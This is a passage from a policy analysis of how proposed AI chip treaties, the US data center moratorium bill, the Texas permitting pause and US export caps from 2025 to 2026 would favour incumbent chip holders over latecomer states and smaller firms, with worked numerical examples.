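
States outside the agreement would fare much worse. Under the draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. An outsider's existing AI chips would probably wear out within six years and would be hard to replace. Outsiders could still rent monitored capacity in a member state, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition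 could stop that too. If there were credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage or bomb its data centers as a last resort. A state with few chips may therefore have to choose between joining an agreement that favours the leaders and being much worse off outside it.

A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. In principle, this prevents a state from leaving and switching its chips back on within days. An incumbent's exemption also lasts only as long as its membership. A small state could probably be forced to comply, but it is hard to see who would force the United States or China. The drafters point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building weapons. They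 suggest that the two powers could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, or keep important hardware in third countries.

### Plan A

The second proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would slow AI development rather than halt it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It is written as a year-by-year story, but it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

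Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments locate all existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where each side can audit the other. Most of the chips are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, give a similar figure, about 99%, for the computing capacity in large data centers that states could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

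Under Plan A, nobody has to give up chips, and the same companies keep training models. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable a model may be and raise it for both countries at the same time. They raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at models about as able as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The ceiling serves the same purpose as MIRI's training cap, but it rises over time. It would also end the American lead in models, which is one reason the project thinks China would agree.

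Equal model quality does not imply equal numbers of chips. Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint control, and the two governments tell manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers. The way they divided new chips would determine how long an incumbent kept its lead in capacity. Suppose A starts with 900,000 H100-equivalents and B with 100,000, factories make a million more for them each year, and no chips wear out. If the two states divide the new chips in proportion to existing holdings, A stays nine times as large as B, and the gap grows from 800,000 to 4.8 million after five years. If they divide them equally, the gap stays at 800,000, but after five years A is only 1.3 times as large as B. B can catch up only if it gets more than half of the new chips.

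The division would matter more under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because Plan A allows much more capable models. Its scenario has millions or even billions of AIs working at the level of top human experts, and a country with nine times the chips could run nine times as many. Alexander recognises a related danger in economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would pull ahead ninefold in ten years and could easily crush China. In the scenario, all the countries involved agree to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they monitor together.

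### What Plan A offers other states

Other countries join later and have little say. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as something like observers, who agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI creates. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI on its own.

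Some of these countries would have more bargaining power than that suggests. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually need every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Taiwan could bargain hard, since the two powers couldn't control the supply of new chips without ASML and TSMC. A country with neither chips nor chipmakers would have to rely on the two powers' goodwill. But Plan A would give such a country more than MIRI's draft does, and a data center on its own territory is harder to take back than access to AI services.

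### Whether the declarations can be trusted

Alexander says the deal needs no trust because it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its computing capacity, since inspectors would check everything later against that figure. Each side would also have to trust the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and trust that the other was not using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems don't exist yet, and core work on several of them hasn't begun or is behind schedule.

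Existing estimates show how hard the first declaration would be to check. ChinaTalk's figure for China, made without access to Chinese sites or manufacturers' records, could be wrong by a factor of ten. Inspectors under a treaty would have access to both, so their count could be far more accurate. Smuggled chips would remain a problem, because a customer record shows only the first buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

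The project's main reply is that a few hidden chips wouldn't be enough to win. It calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its computing capacity, China would need more than ten years to develop AI that could improve itself fast enough to give it a decisive advantage, and the declared projects would keep advancing in the meantime. The project considers its estimates for secret projects very uncertain, and its team disagreed about them.

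The same percentage is also a much larger number of chips for an incumbent. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the capacity that Chinese companies owned was about 15,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of what the five American hyperscalers owned was more than 200,000. Allowing the same percentage of chips to go undetected in both countries would leave the Americans with about 14 times as many undetected chips. China could reasonably ask that inspectors find a larger share of the American stock.

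MIRI's draft can tolerate fewer hidden chips than Plan A. Working together, 15,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in about 19 hours. Declared models would have stopped improving under the draft, so a secret project could eventually overtake them. Under Plan A, a secret project would have to catch up with models that were still improving, at least until the pause in the mid-2030s.

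### Whether both sides would keep the deal

Friedman's second objection is that inspections can't give either state a reason to stay in an agreement. One that suits both governments when they sign may stop suiting one of them once it has new leaders, better technology or more power than its rival.

The AI Futures Project worries about this too, and would respond by moving quickly. *Introducing Plan A* describes a collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. Alexander notes that the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades before they broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two. Both sides would also get better AI and more wealth every year they stay in the deal.

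That doesn't fully answer Friedman. Growing benefits give both sides a reason to stay, but as each side becomes able to run more powerful AI, it also has more to gain by leaving first. A state with most of the chips would have the best chance of winning a race that resumed, so it would be the most tempted to leave. An uneven starting stock could therefore make the agreement less stable as well as less fair. MIRI's draft keeps that temptation smaller by holding models near their present level, and it also sets severe consequences for leaving. But it gives members little new to look forward to over what may be decades.

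### A fixed share of each developer's computing

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a narrower plan for the United States alone. Each American AI developer would use a fixed share of its computing capacity for serving customers and for safety research, leaving less for building more powerful models.

A rule of this kind slows every firm in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. Suppose, for illustration, that the required share is 60%. OpenAI was using about 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI about 615,000. After setting aside 60%, OpenAI has 697,200 left for other work and SpaceXAI has 246,000. OpenAI has about 2.8 times SpaceXAI's capacity both before and after. The same holds for any required share below 100%, because each firm keeps the same fraction of its capacity. The absolute gap does shrink, from 1,128,000 to 451,200.

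The calculation assumes that each firm would otherwise put all its capacity into other work. In practice, firms differ, and a new one usually has few customers to serve. An entrant with 50,000 H100-equivalents might put 90% of them, or 45,000, into building its first model. The rule would cut that to 20,000. If OpenAI already spent 60% of its capacity on customers and safety research, it would lose nothing. It would go from having about 15 times the entrant's capacity for building models to about 35 times. Applying the same percentage to every firm can therefore entrench established firms, unless the rule exempts small developers or gives them time to find customers.

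## The US data center moratorium bill and smaller AI firms

Like a limit on new chip production, a ban on building data centers exempts every chip already running. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would impose such a ban nationwide until Congress passes new laws on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced a House version with the same operative clauses on 24 June.

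In March, *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the bill all but certain to fail. Its prospects have improved only slightly since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House in the November elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the present bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, and Trump would probably veto a new one. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

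### Which sites the bill covers

A site of any size counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 14,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so two of them in one rack would meet the equipment test.

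The bill doesn't define "at scale", so a company that wanted to install 3,000 chips and its lenders couldn't be sure the project was allowed, even though it would be far below 20 megawatts. The bill counts connected sites under common control as one data center, which deals with owners who might split a large site into small ones.

### What an existing site may still do

The bill forbids only "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers, so owners could keep running their sites at full capacity, training models, serving customers and renting out chips as before. Because construction and upgrading may not "commence or proceed", builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites.

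The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, so it is less clear whether an owner could swap old chips for new ones. Its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing a rack of H100s with a rack of faster chips would probably count as upgrading. Replacing a broken chip with another of the same model looks more like a repair.

The sponsors' descriptions of the ban are narrower than the bill's wording. A summary of the bill, *Section by Section* (2026), applies the ban to upgrading "all new" projects, which could leave out existing sites. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing sites, and swapping chips inside the same building might not count as expansion. A court would normally give the bill's wording more weight than either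 description.

If swaps were legal, existing sites would be the only places in the country where anyone could install new chips at scale. Electricity would limit the gain from each swap. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents but uses about twice as much power as an H100, so a site already at its power limit would gain only about 25% in peak capacity by replacing all its H100s. If swaps were illegal, the exempt stock would shrink as chips failed and spare parts ran out. That would weaken the owners' advantage over time but also leave less capacity for renters.

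### How the moratorium would end

The moratorium has no end date. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and set conditions for new data centers. The data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could instead repeal the Act.

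The conditions on data centers apply only to sites that firms build or upgrade after the moratorium ends. Incumbents with older sites that they don't upgrade could therefore keep a cost advantage over new builders even after construction resumes.

The bill would also stop firms from responding by building abroad. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The United States wouldn't yet have such laws itself, so at first the ban would probably cover almost every country. A hyperscaler couldn't ship its spare chips to Ireland. An Irish cloud company could still rent out the chips it already had, but it couldn't buy American chips to serve the customers that American clouds turned away.

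### Why rental prices would rise

Normally, a high rental price leads companies to add chips until the price falls back to roughly the cost of supplying one more. Suppose that cost, including the building and electricity, is $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Under a freeze nobody can add chips, so when demand grows, the price rises until enough customers decide not to rent.

How far the price rises depends on how much customers cut their use in response. If demand at any given price grows by a factor *g*, and each 1% rise in price cuts use by about *e*%, the price is multiplied by *g*^(1/*e*). For example, if demand grows by half in a year, a $2 price rises to $2.45 when *e* = 2, $3 when *e* = 1, and $4.50 when *e* = 0.5.

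At $3 per chip-hour instead of $2, an owner that rents out 100,000 H100-equivalents around the clock collects an extra $876 million a year for the same chips. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent. A tenant with a long lease at $2 keeps the benefit until the lease runs out, and then the owner gets it. A hyperscaler that uses its own chips collects no rental income from them, but its competitors have to pay $3 for computing that costs the hyperscaler $2 or less.

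### Four kinds of firm

A moratorium would stop much of a hyperscaler's planned growth but still leave it further ahead of smaller rivals in relative terms. Suppose a hyperscaler has a million H100-equivalents running and another 400,000 planned for unfinished sites, while a smaller cloud provider has 20,000 running and 40,000 planned. If both finish building, the hyperscaler will be 23 times as large as the smaller provider. If both have to stop, it will remain 50 times as large. The hyperscaler would lose ten times as many planned chips, but they make up only 29% of its future capacity, compared with two thirds for the smaller provider.

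A large developer that rents its computing power, such as OpenAI, would pay more as its leases expired. If rents rose by $1 an hour for each of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, it would pay about $15 billion more a year. OpenAI could pass some of that on to customers, but it couldn't avoid the higher rents by building its own data centers, because the bill would stop projects like the proposed OpenAI data center in Georgia that Newsweek mentions.

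The smaller cloud provider would have to keep paying for its unfinished site. If it had borrowed $1 billion at 10%, it would owe $100 million a year in interest. At the higher price, its 20,000 running chips would bring in an extra $175 million a year, enough to cover the interest, but only if it could raise its customers' rents quickly. A provider whose first site was half built would have no such income and might have to sell to a larger company that could afford to wait. It could finish the building for ordinary computing, with air cooling and low-power racks, but would probably earn much less from it. Compensation would also be uncertain. The Supreme Court's Lake Tahoe decision concerned a temporary halt, so owners would have a somewhat better case against a moratorium with no end date.

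A start-up that needs 1,000 chips for all of next year would pay $26.3 million instead of $17.5 million. It might also have trouble finding an owner willing to rent to it, because a large customer can commit to more chips for longer. It could install a few chips if they didn't amount to AI "at scale", rent existing capacity abroad, or adapt an open model instead of training one. These options might be enough for a company that makes an application, but they wouldn't help much if the company wants to train a model to compete with OpenAI's.

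### The Texas pause

Texas tried a narrower freeze in August 2026. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators would have to audit every data center waiting for a grid connection before any could proceed. The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

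The pause reached fewer projects than the announcement suggested. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), ERCOT said it could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts. Smaller sites could go ahead, as could sites that built their own power plants and didn't need the grid. El Paso and parts of East Texas and the Panhandle are outside ERCOT's grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers faced possible delays.

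The 75-megawatt limit was useful to smaller firms. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site just under that limit can hold more than 50,000 H100s, plenty for most start-ups and many cloud providers. The federal bill sets a lower limit of 20 megawatts and also covers smaller sites that do AI work at scale.

The exclusion for self-powered sites favoured firms with more money. A new gas plant costs roughly $2,000 per kilowatt, so 100 megawatts would cost about $200 million before any backup. That could power about 71,000 H100s, which at $25,000 each would cost about $1.8 billion, or nine times as much as the plant, so a company that could afford the chips could often afford the plant. Getting a plant quickly is harder, because manufacturers of large turbines have waiting lists of several years and require money up front. Hyperscalers can order early for many sites at once. A well-funded newcomer can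 also get power this way, as xAI, founded in 2023, did when it relied heavily on gas turbines to start its first Memphis data center. A small provider that borrows against each site as it builds would find it much harder.

On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott largely closed this route for sites that still needed permits. He told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers, including permits for power generation, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026). Firms that already had permits were better placed than those that had just applied. Some permitting continued despite the order. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reports that two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed. By 18 November the regulator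 had resumed its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

A pause of a few months in one state should have little effect on national rental prices, because firms can build elsewhere. But it hurts a company whose only project is in that state more than a company with projects in ten states.

### Do limits on AI protect the leaders?

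Most people who say that limits protect the leaders are talking about AI regulation in general, not chips. The Mozilla Foundation's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) warned that rushed regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Its signatories included a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz similarly argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that large companies use regulation to keep out start-ups. An opinion piece about the moratorium, Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), blames politicians' earlier regulations for entrenching dominant firms, but it doesn't explain how a freeze on data centers would do so.

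In a joint statement in July 2024, the European Commission, the British competition authority and the two US antitrust agencies warned that a few companies could exploit their control of specialised chips and computing capacity. They were describing a market without a construction ban. A ban would make that control more valuable, because customers could no longer turn to a new supplier.

The data center industry opposes the bill for other reasons. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would harm American competitiveness. The critics in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) likewise focus on China and lost growth. The industry's opposition is consistent with a freeze benefiting incumbents, because a company can gain market share and still make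 less money than it would have made by expanding. The hyperscalers probably expect to lose more from cancelled growth than they would gain from higher rents.

Supporters of the bill see it as a check on Big Tech companies. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders says that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of the economy and democracy. A freeze would slow those companies but wouldn't make them smaller relative to their rivals. Slowing them may matter more to Sanders than reducing their market share.

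Supporters of other AI rules have a more direct reply, which is that a law can exempt small firms. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its sponsor argued that start-ups therefore had little to fear. An exemption works for safety tests and reporting duties, because a legislature can limit these to large developers. It works less well for a construction ban, because even an exempt start-up would need someone to build the data center where it rents computing power.

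Congress could instead make companies pay to expand. The Senate has passed a separate bill, by 62 votes to 33, that would make data centers above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Building would become more expensive, but newcomers could still build. If Congress preferred a freeze, it could tax the extra income that owners earn from scarcity or set aside some capacity for new firms. The moratorium bill does call for sharing the wealth that AI companies create, but only as a condition for ending the freeze, so owners would keep the extra income until then.

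## US export caps on other countries, 2025 to 2026

The US government has used export controls to limit how many AI chips other countries may add, without limiting its own firms' chip stocks. The controls cover even chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first set of caps, the AI Diffusion Framework, in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The Bureau never enforced the framework, but it remains a rare official attempt to divide AI chips among countries.

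### Three groups of countries

The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries by how much the US government trusted them. Companies based in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could import unlimited numbers of chips after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The framework capped chip imports for all other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of capped countries at about 120.

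The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a limit in the rule by 15,800 gives the number of H100s it allowed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
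| One country's allowance, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved national firm in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A capped country could expect approval for its purchases until it had used up its allowance, and refusal after that. The rule didn't divide the allowance among a country's firms, and applicants needed a purchase order, so one large company could have used it all before a start-up had raised the money to apply.

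The framework also grandfathered the early buyers among the capped countries, because chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count toward the cap. A country that already had 30,000 H100s could reach 80,000 by the end of 2027, while one with none could reach 50,000. Replacements for broken chips apparently did count, because the Bureau would add up everything it had licensed since the start of 2025. The rule subtracted lost and failed chips only from the stocks of approved national firms.

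Small orders, up to 1,700 H100s a year for each company, needed no licence and didn't count towards the country's allowance. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, particularly those from universities and hospitals. A hundred separate companies could together import 170,000 H100s a year, more than three times their country's allowance for the whole period. But subsidiaries had to share their parent company's limit, and the exemption didn't let buyers pass chips on to each other within the country. The exemption helped a country have many small users of AI without letting any of them build a large cluster. At half their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

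### One country's allowance and one American cluster

xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, has six times the capacity that a capped country could import under its ordinary allowance in three years. If a country put its whole allowance into one cluster and ran it at half its peak speed for 100 days, it could train a model with about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 1 could manage 2.6 × 10²⁷.

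The country's model would still have used about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4, so the cap didn't rule out serious AI development. But the country would have had to take all those chips away from its businesses, hospitals and universities for more than three months. All 120 allowances together came to about 6 million H100-equivalents, while Google alone owned about 5 million at the end of 2025.

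The cap would have mattered more each year as the market grew. A country that started 2025 with 10,000 H100-equivalents and tripled its stock every year, as the world did in 2025, would have had 270,000 by the end of 2027. If the cap had allowed it to add only 50,000, it would have stopped at 60,000 during 2026. American firms had no limit at home and could have bought some of the chips that capped countries could not.

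### What approved cloud firms could build abroad

Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for approval to build data centers in capped countries without a separate licence for each shipment. An approved firm had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing capacity in the United States and those allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. An American firm also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States.

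With 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could have put 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the country's own allowance. Those chips wouldn't have counted against the allowance, because the Bureau counted only chips it had licensed to the country. A smaller approved firm with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 there. Both firms faced the same percentage limits, so the one with the larger stock could expand much further into a new market.

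A capped country could therefore have hosted a great deal of computing that it didn't own. Its companies could have rented that capacity, but the owners and the US government would have set the terms. Approved firms would have needed permission to train the largest closed models in capped countries, even in their own data centers. The White House described this part of the policy as "keeping frontier training at home".

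A local company could grow past the national allowance only by applying to become an approved national firm, with a limit that started at 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose to 320,000 in 2027. Its government first needed an agreement with the United States. The company had to meet American security standards, report its customers and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. An ambitious latecomer therefore had far more room to grow than the national allowance suggests, but only under American supervision, and the ban on training the largest models still applied.

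### Why the caps never took effect

Nvidia attacked the framework on the day it came out, saying it would hold back innovation worldwide without making the United States safer. The company had a commercial interest, since the caps would have limited its sales in most countries.

The European Commission objected too. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, and two senior commissioners said the EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits. Poland, a NATO ally left off the list, also complained publicly. The cap treated members differently, which was awkward for a single market in which companies normally buy and sell across borders.

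Some of the American firms that the rule favoured also opposed it. Oracle warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. For a similar reason, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the caps on friendly countries. As with the moratorium bill, both companies evidently expected to lose more from slower growth than they gained over their rivals. Anthropic, which mostly rents its chips, wanted to keep the caps and proposed lowering the limit on small orders.

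The AI diffusion rule's main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days before, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the rule. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

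Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and the deals under discussion there suggest that his administration preferred bargaining with individual countries to a uniform cap. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. G42's 100,000 a year would alone have been double the number of chips in the country's ordinary three-year allowance, and more than double its computing capacity. A rich state with cheap energy could do much better by bargaining than under the cap, but a poorer one might have done better under it, with a presumption of approval for 50,000 H100s and nothing required in return.

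### The draft of early 2026

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft of the promised replacement that would have made large exports depend on what the buyer's country offered. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the US government was considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American AI data centers. The Commerce Department withdrew the planned rule later that month without publishing it.

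Unlike a cap, an investment condition would have let a country keep expanding its stock of chips, but only while helping the American stock to grow too. If the country had to pay for one chip in the United States for every chip it imported, for example, it could never have closed the absolute gap by importing, though its share of the total could still have risen. The draft would have favoured countries with more money to spend, whereas the 2025 framework gave Luxembourg and India the same ordinary allowance.

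### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau issued new controls on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes them as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Press reports had raised questions about his connection to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Malaysia. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026). Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. At $25,000 per H100, a country's full allowance under the 2025 framework would have cost $1.25 billion, so Megaspeed spent almost four times that amount.

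*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also formally repeals the 2025 framework, including its exemption for small orders, so a Malaysian university would normally need a licence even for a modest number of data center chips.

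Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, don't need the licence for the five countries as long as someone reports the shipments. Law firms disagree about who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the duty on the exporter, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipients must report monthly.

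The exemption gives American companies a head start even though the rule sets no fixed cap. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud provider each want to install 10,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur. Microsoft can import them right away, while the Malaysian provider has to wait for a licence it may not get. If the wait is four months and each chip rents for $2 an hour, the provider loses about $58 million in rent, and its customers may sign long contracts with Microsoft in the meantime. The rule treats the two data centers differently only because of who owns them, since both would be in the same country and could serve the same customers.

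### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers. The November rule tries to stop large-scale renting of this kind. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another country on the US arms embargo list.

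That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 similar chips, a company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, based on the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported using. Katten notes that the rule adds up the capacity of sites that share work or computing resources. A Chinese company could therefore rent small clusters in different places for separate projects, but it couldn't legally combine them for one large training run without a licence.

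The rule doesn't exempt existing contracts. A data center that was already supplying more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. It can also need permission for chips it bought years ago if it starts using them for a Chinese customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Bureau also says its rules have forbidden this kind of rental since 2023, which is likely to surprise many companies in the region. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt from the new rental control.

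Chinese AI companies expected a rule and tried to reserve capacity abroad before it arrived, according to The Tech Portal, citing Reuters. Opponents of grandfathering predict this kind of rush before a cut-off date. The rule also covers earlier contracts, so reserving early may not have helped the companies much. A chip treaty could also cover earlier deals to discourage a last-minute rush, but it would then be harder to win over the owners and renters who had bought early.

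Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. Malaysia's trade minister said the week before the rule's release that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia has good reason to cooperate, because the Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 2027 and may still change the details.

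The November rule also makes it harder for factories abroad to produce advanced chips for designers in certain countries. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers, for example, can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have another form of approval. A latecomer that can't buy enough American chips may therefore also have trouble getting its own designs made at a foreign factory.

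### Whose lead the rules protect

These rules are good evidence of what a government may do when it has most of the chips and doesn't need anyone else's consent. The White House named American leadership as one of the 2025 framework's aims. The November 2026 rule has a narrower security purpose, but it also favours American owners in the five countries. Both rules protect the US lead in owning chips more than its lead in hosting them, since a capped country could host many more chips than its own companies could buy.

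The evidence on how the caps affect latecomers is much weaker. The framework never restricted any shipments, so nobody can compare how capped and exempt countries grew under it. The November rule has been in force for only a few weeks. Smaller countries' chip stocks also depend on electricity, money and demand. Most of the 120 capped countries would probably never have bought 50,000 H100s by 2027, so the cap would have made no difference to them.

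An export cap can entrench a leader far more than a treaty that exempts existing chips. The United States put no limit on its own growth, whereas a treaty with a holding limit would at least stop an exempt incumbent from adding more chips. Suppose a cap holds state B at 200,000 H100-equivalents while state A's stock grows from 900,000 by 50% a year. After five years A has 6.8 million, or 34 times as many as B, compared with 4.5 times under a treaty that freezes A's stock.

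The United States imposed these caps, so they also can't show which terms latecomers would accept in a negotiation. Poland could complain about its allowance, but it had no vote on it and gave up nothing by objecting. A state negotiating a treaty would have to weigh an unfair share against the danger of no agreement and what the leaders might do to it without one. The Emirati deal shows that a state can sometimes get much more by bargaining, but the UAE bargained over its own imports and didn't ask American firms to stop growing.

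Latecomers might accept a treaty that exempts American chips if it also guaranteed them a supply of new ones. The Bureau withdrew one system of allowances before it took effect, then imposed licences on five countries with three days' notice. A country might therefore value a treaty allowance of 200,000 chips more than permission to buy 300,000 that another government can cancel at any time.

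## What states with few chips have asked for

Governments with few chips have said a lot about access to computing power but very little about a treaty that would limit it. They ask for their own chips, fair terms for renting chips from others, funding, training, and a vote on the rules. An exemption for the leaders' existing chips would hinder some of these demands much more than others. Many of these governments met in 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July.

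### Which countries host AI chips

Two counts by Oxford researchers give the best public evidence for the complaint. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked the websites and customer menus of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each cloud region, a cluster of connected data centers in one area. Only 30 countries had any of the five chips. Seventeen, including the United States and China, had the A100 or H100, then the chips best suited to training. The other 13 had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running trained models. The researchers called the rest of the world the "Compute Desert".

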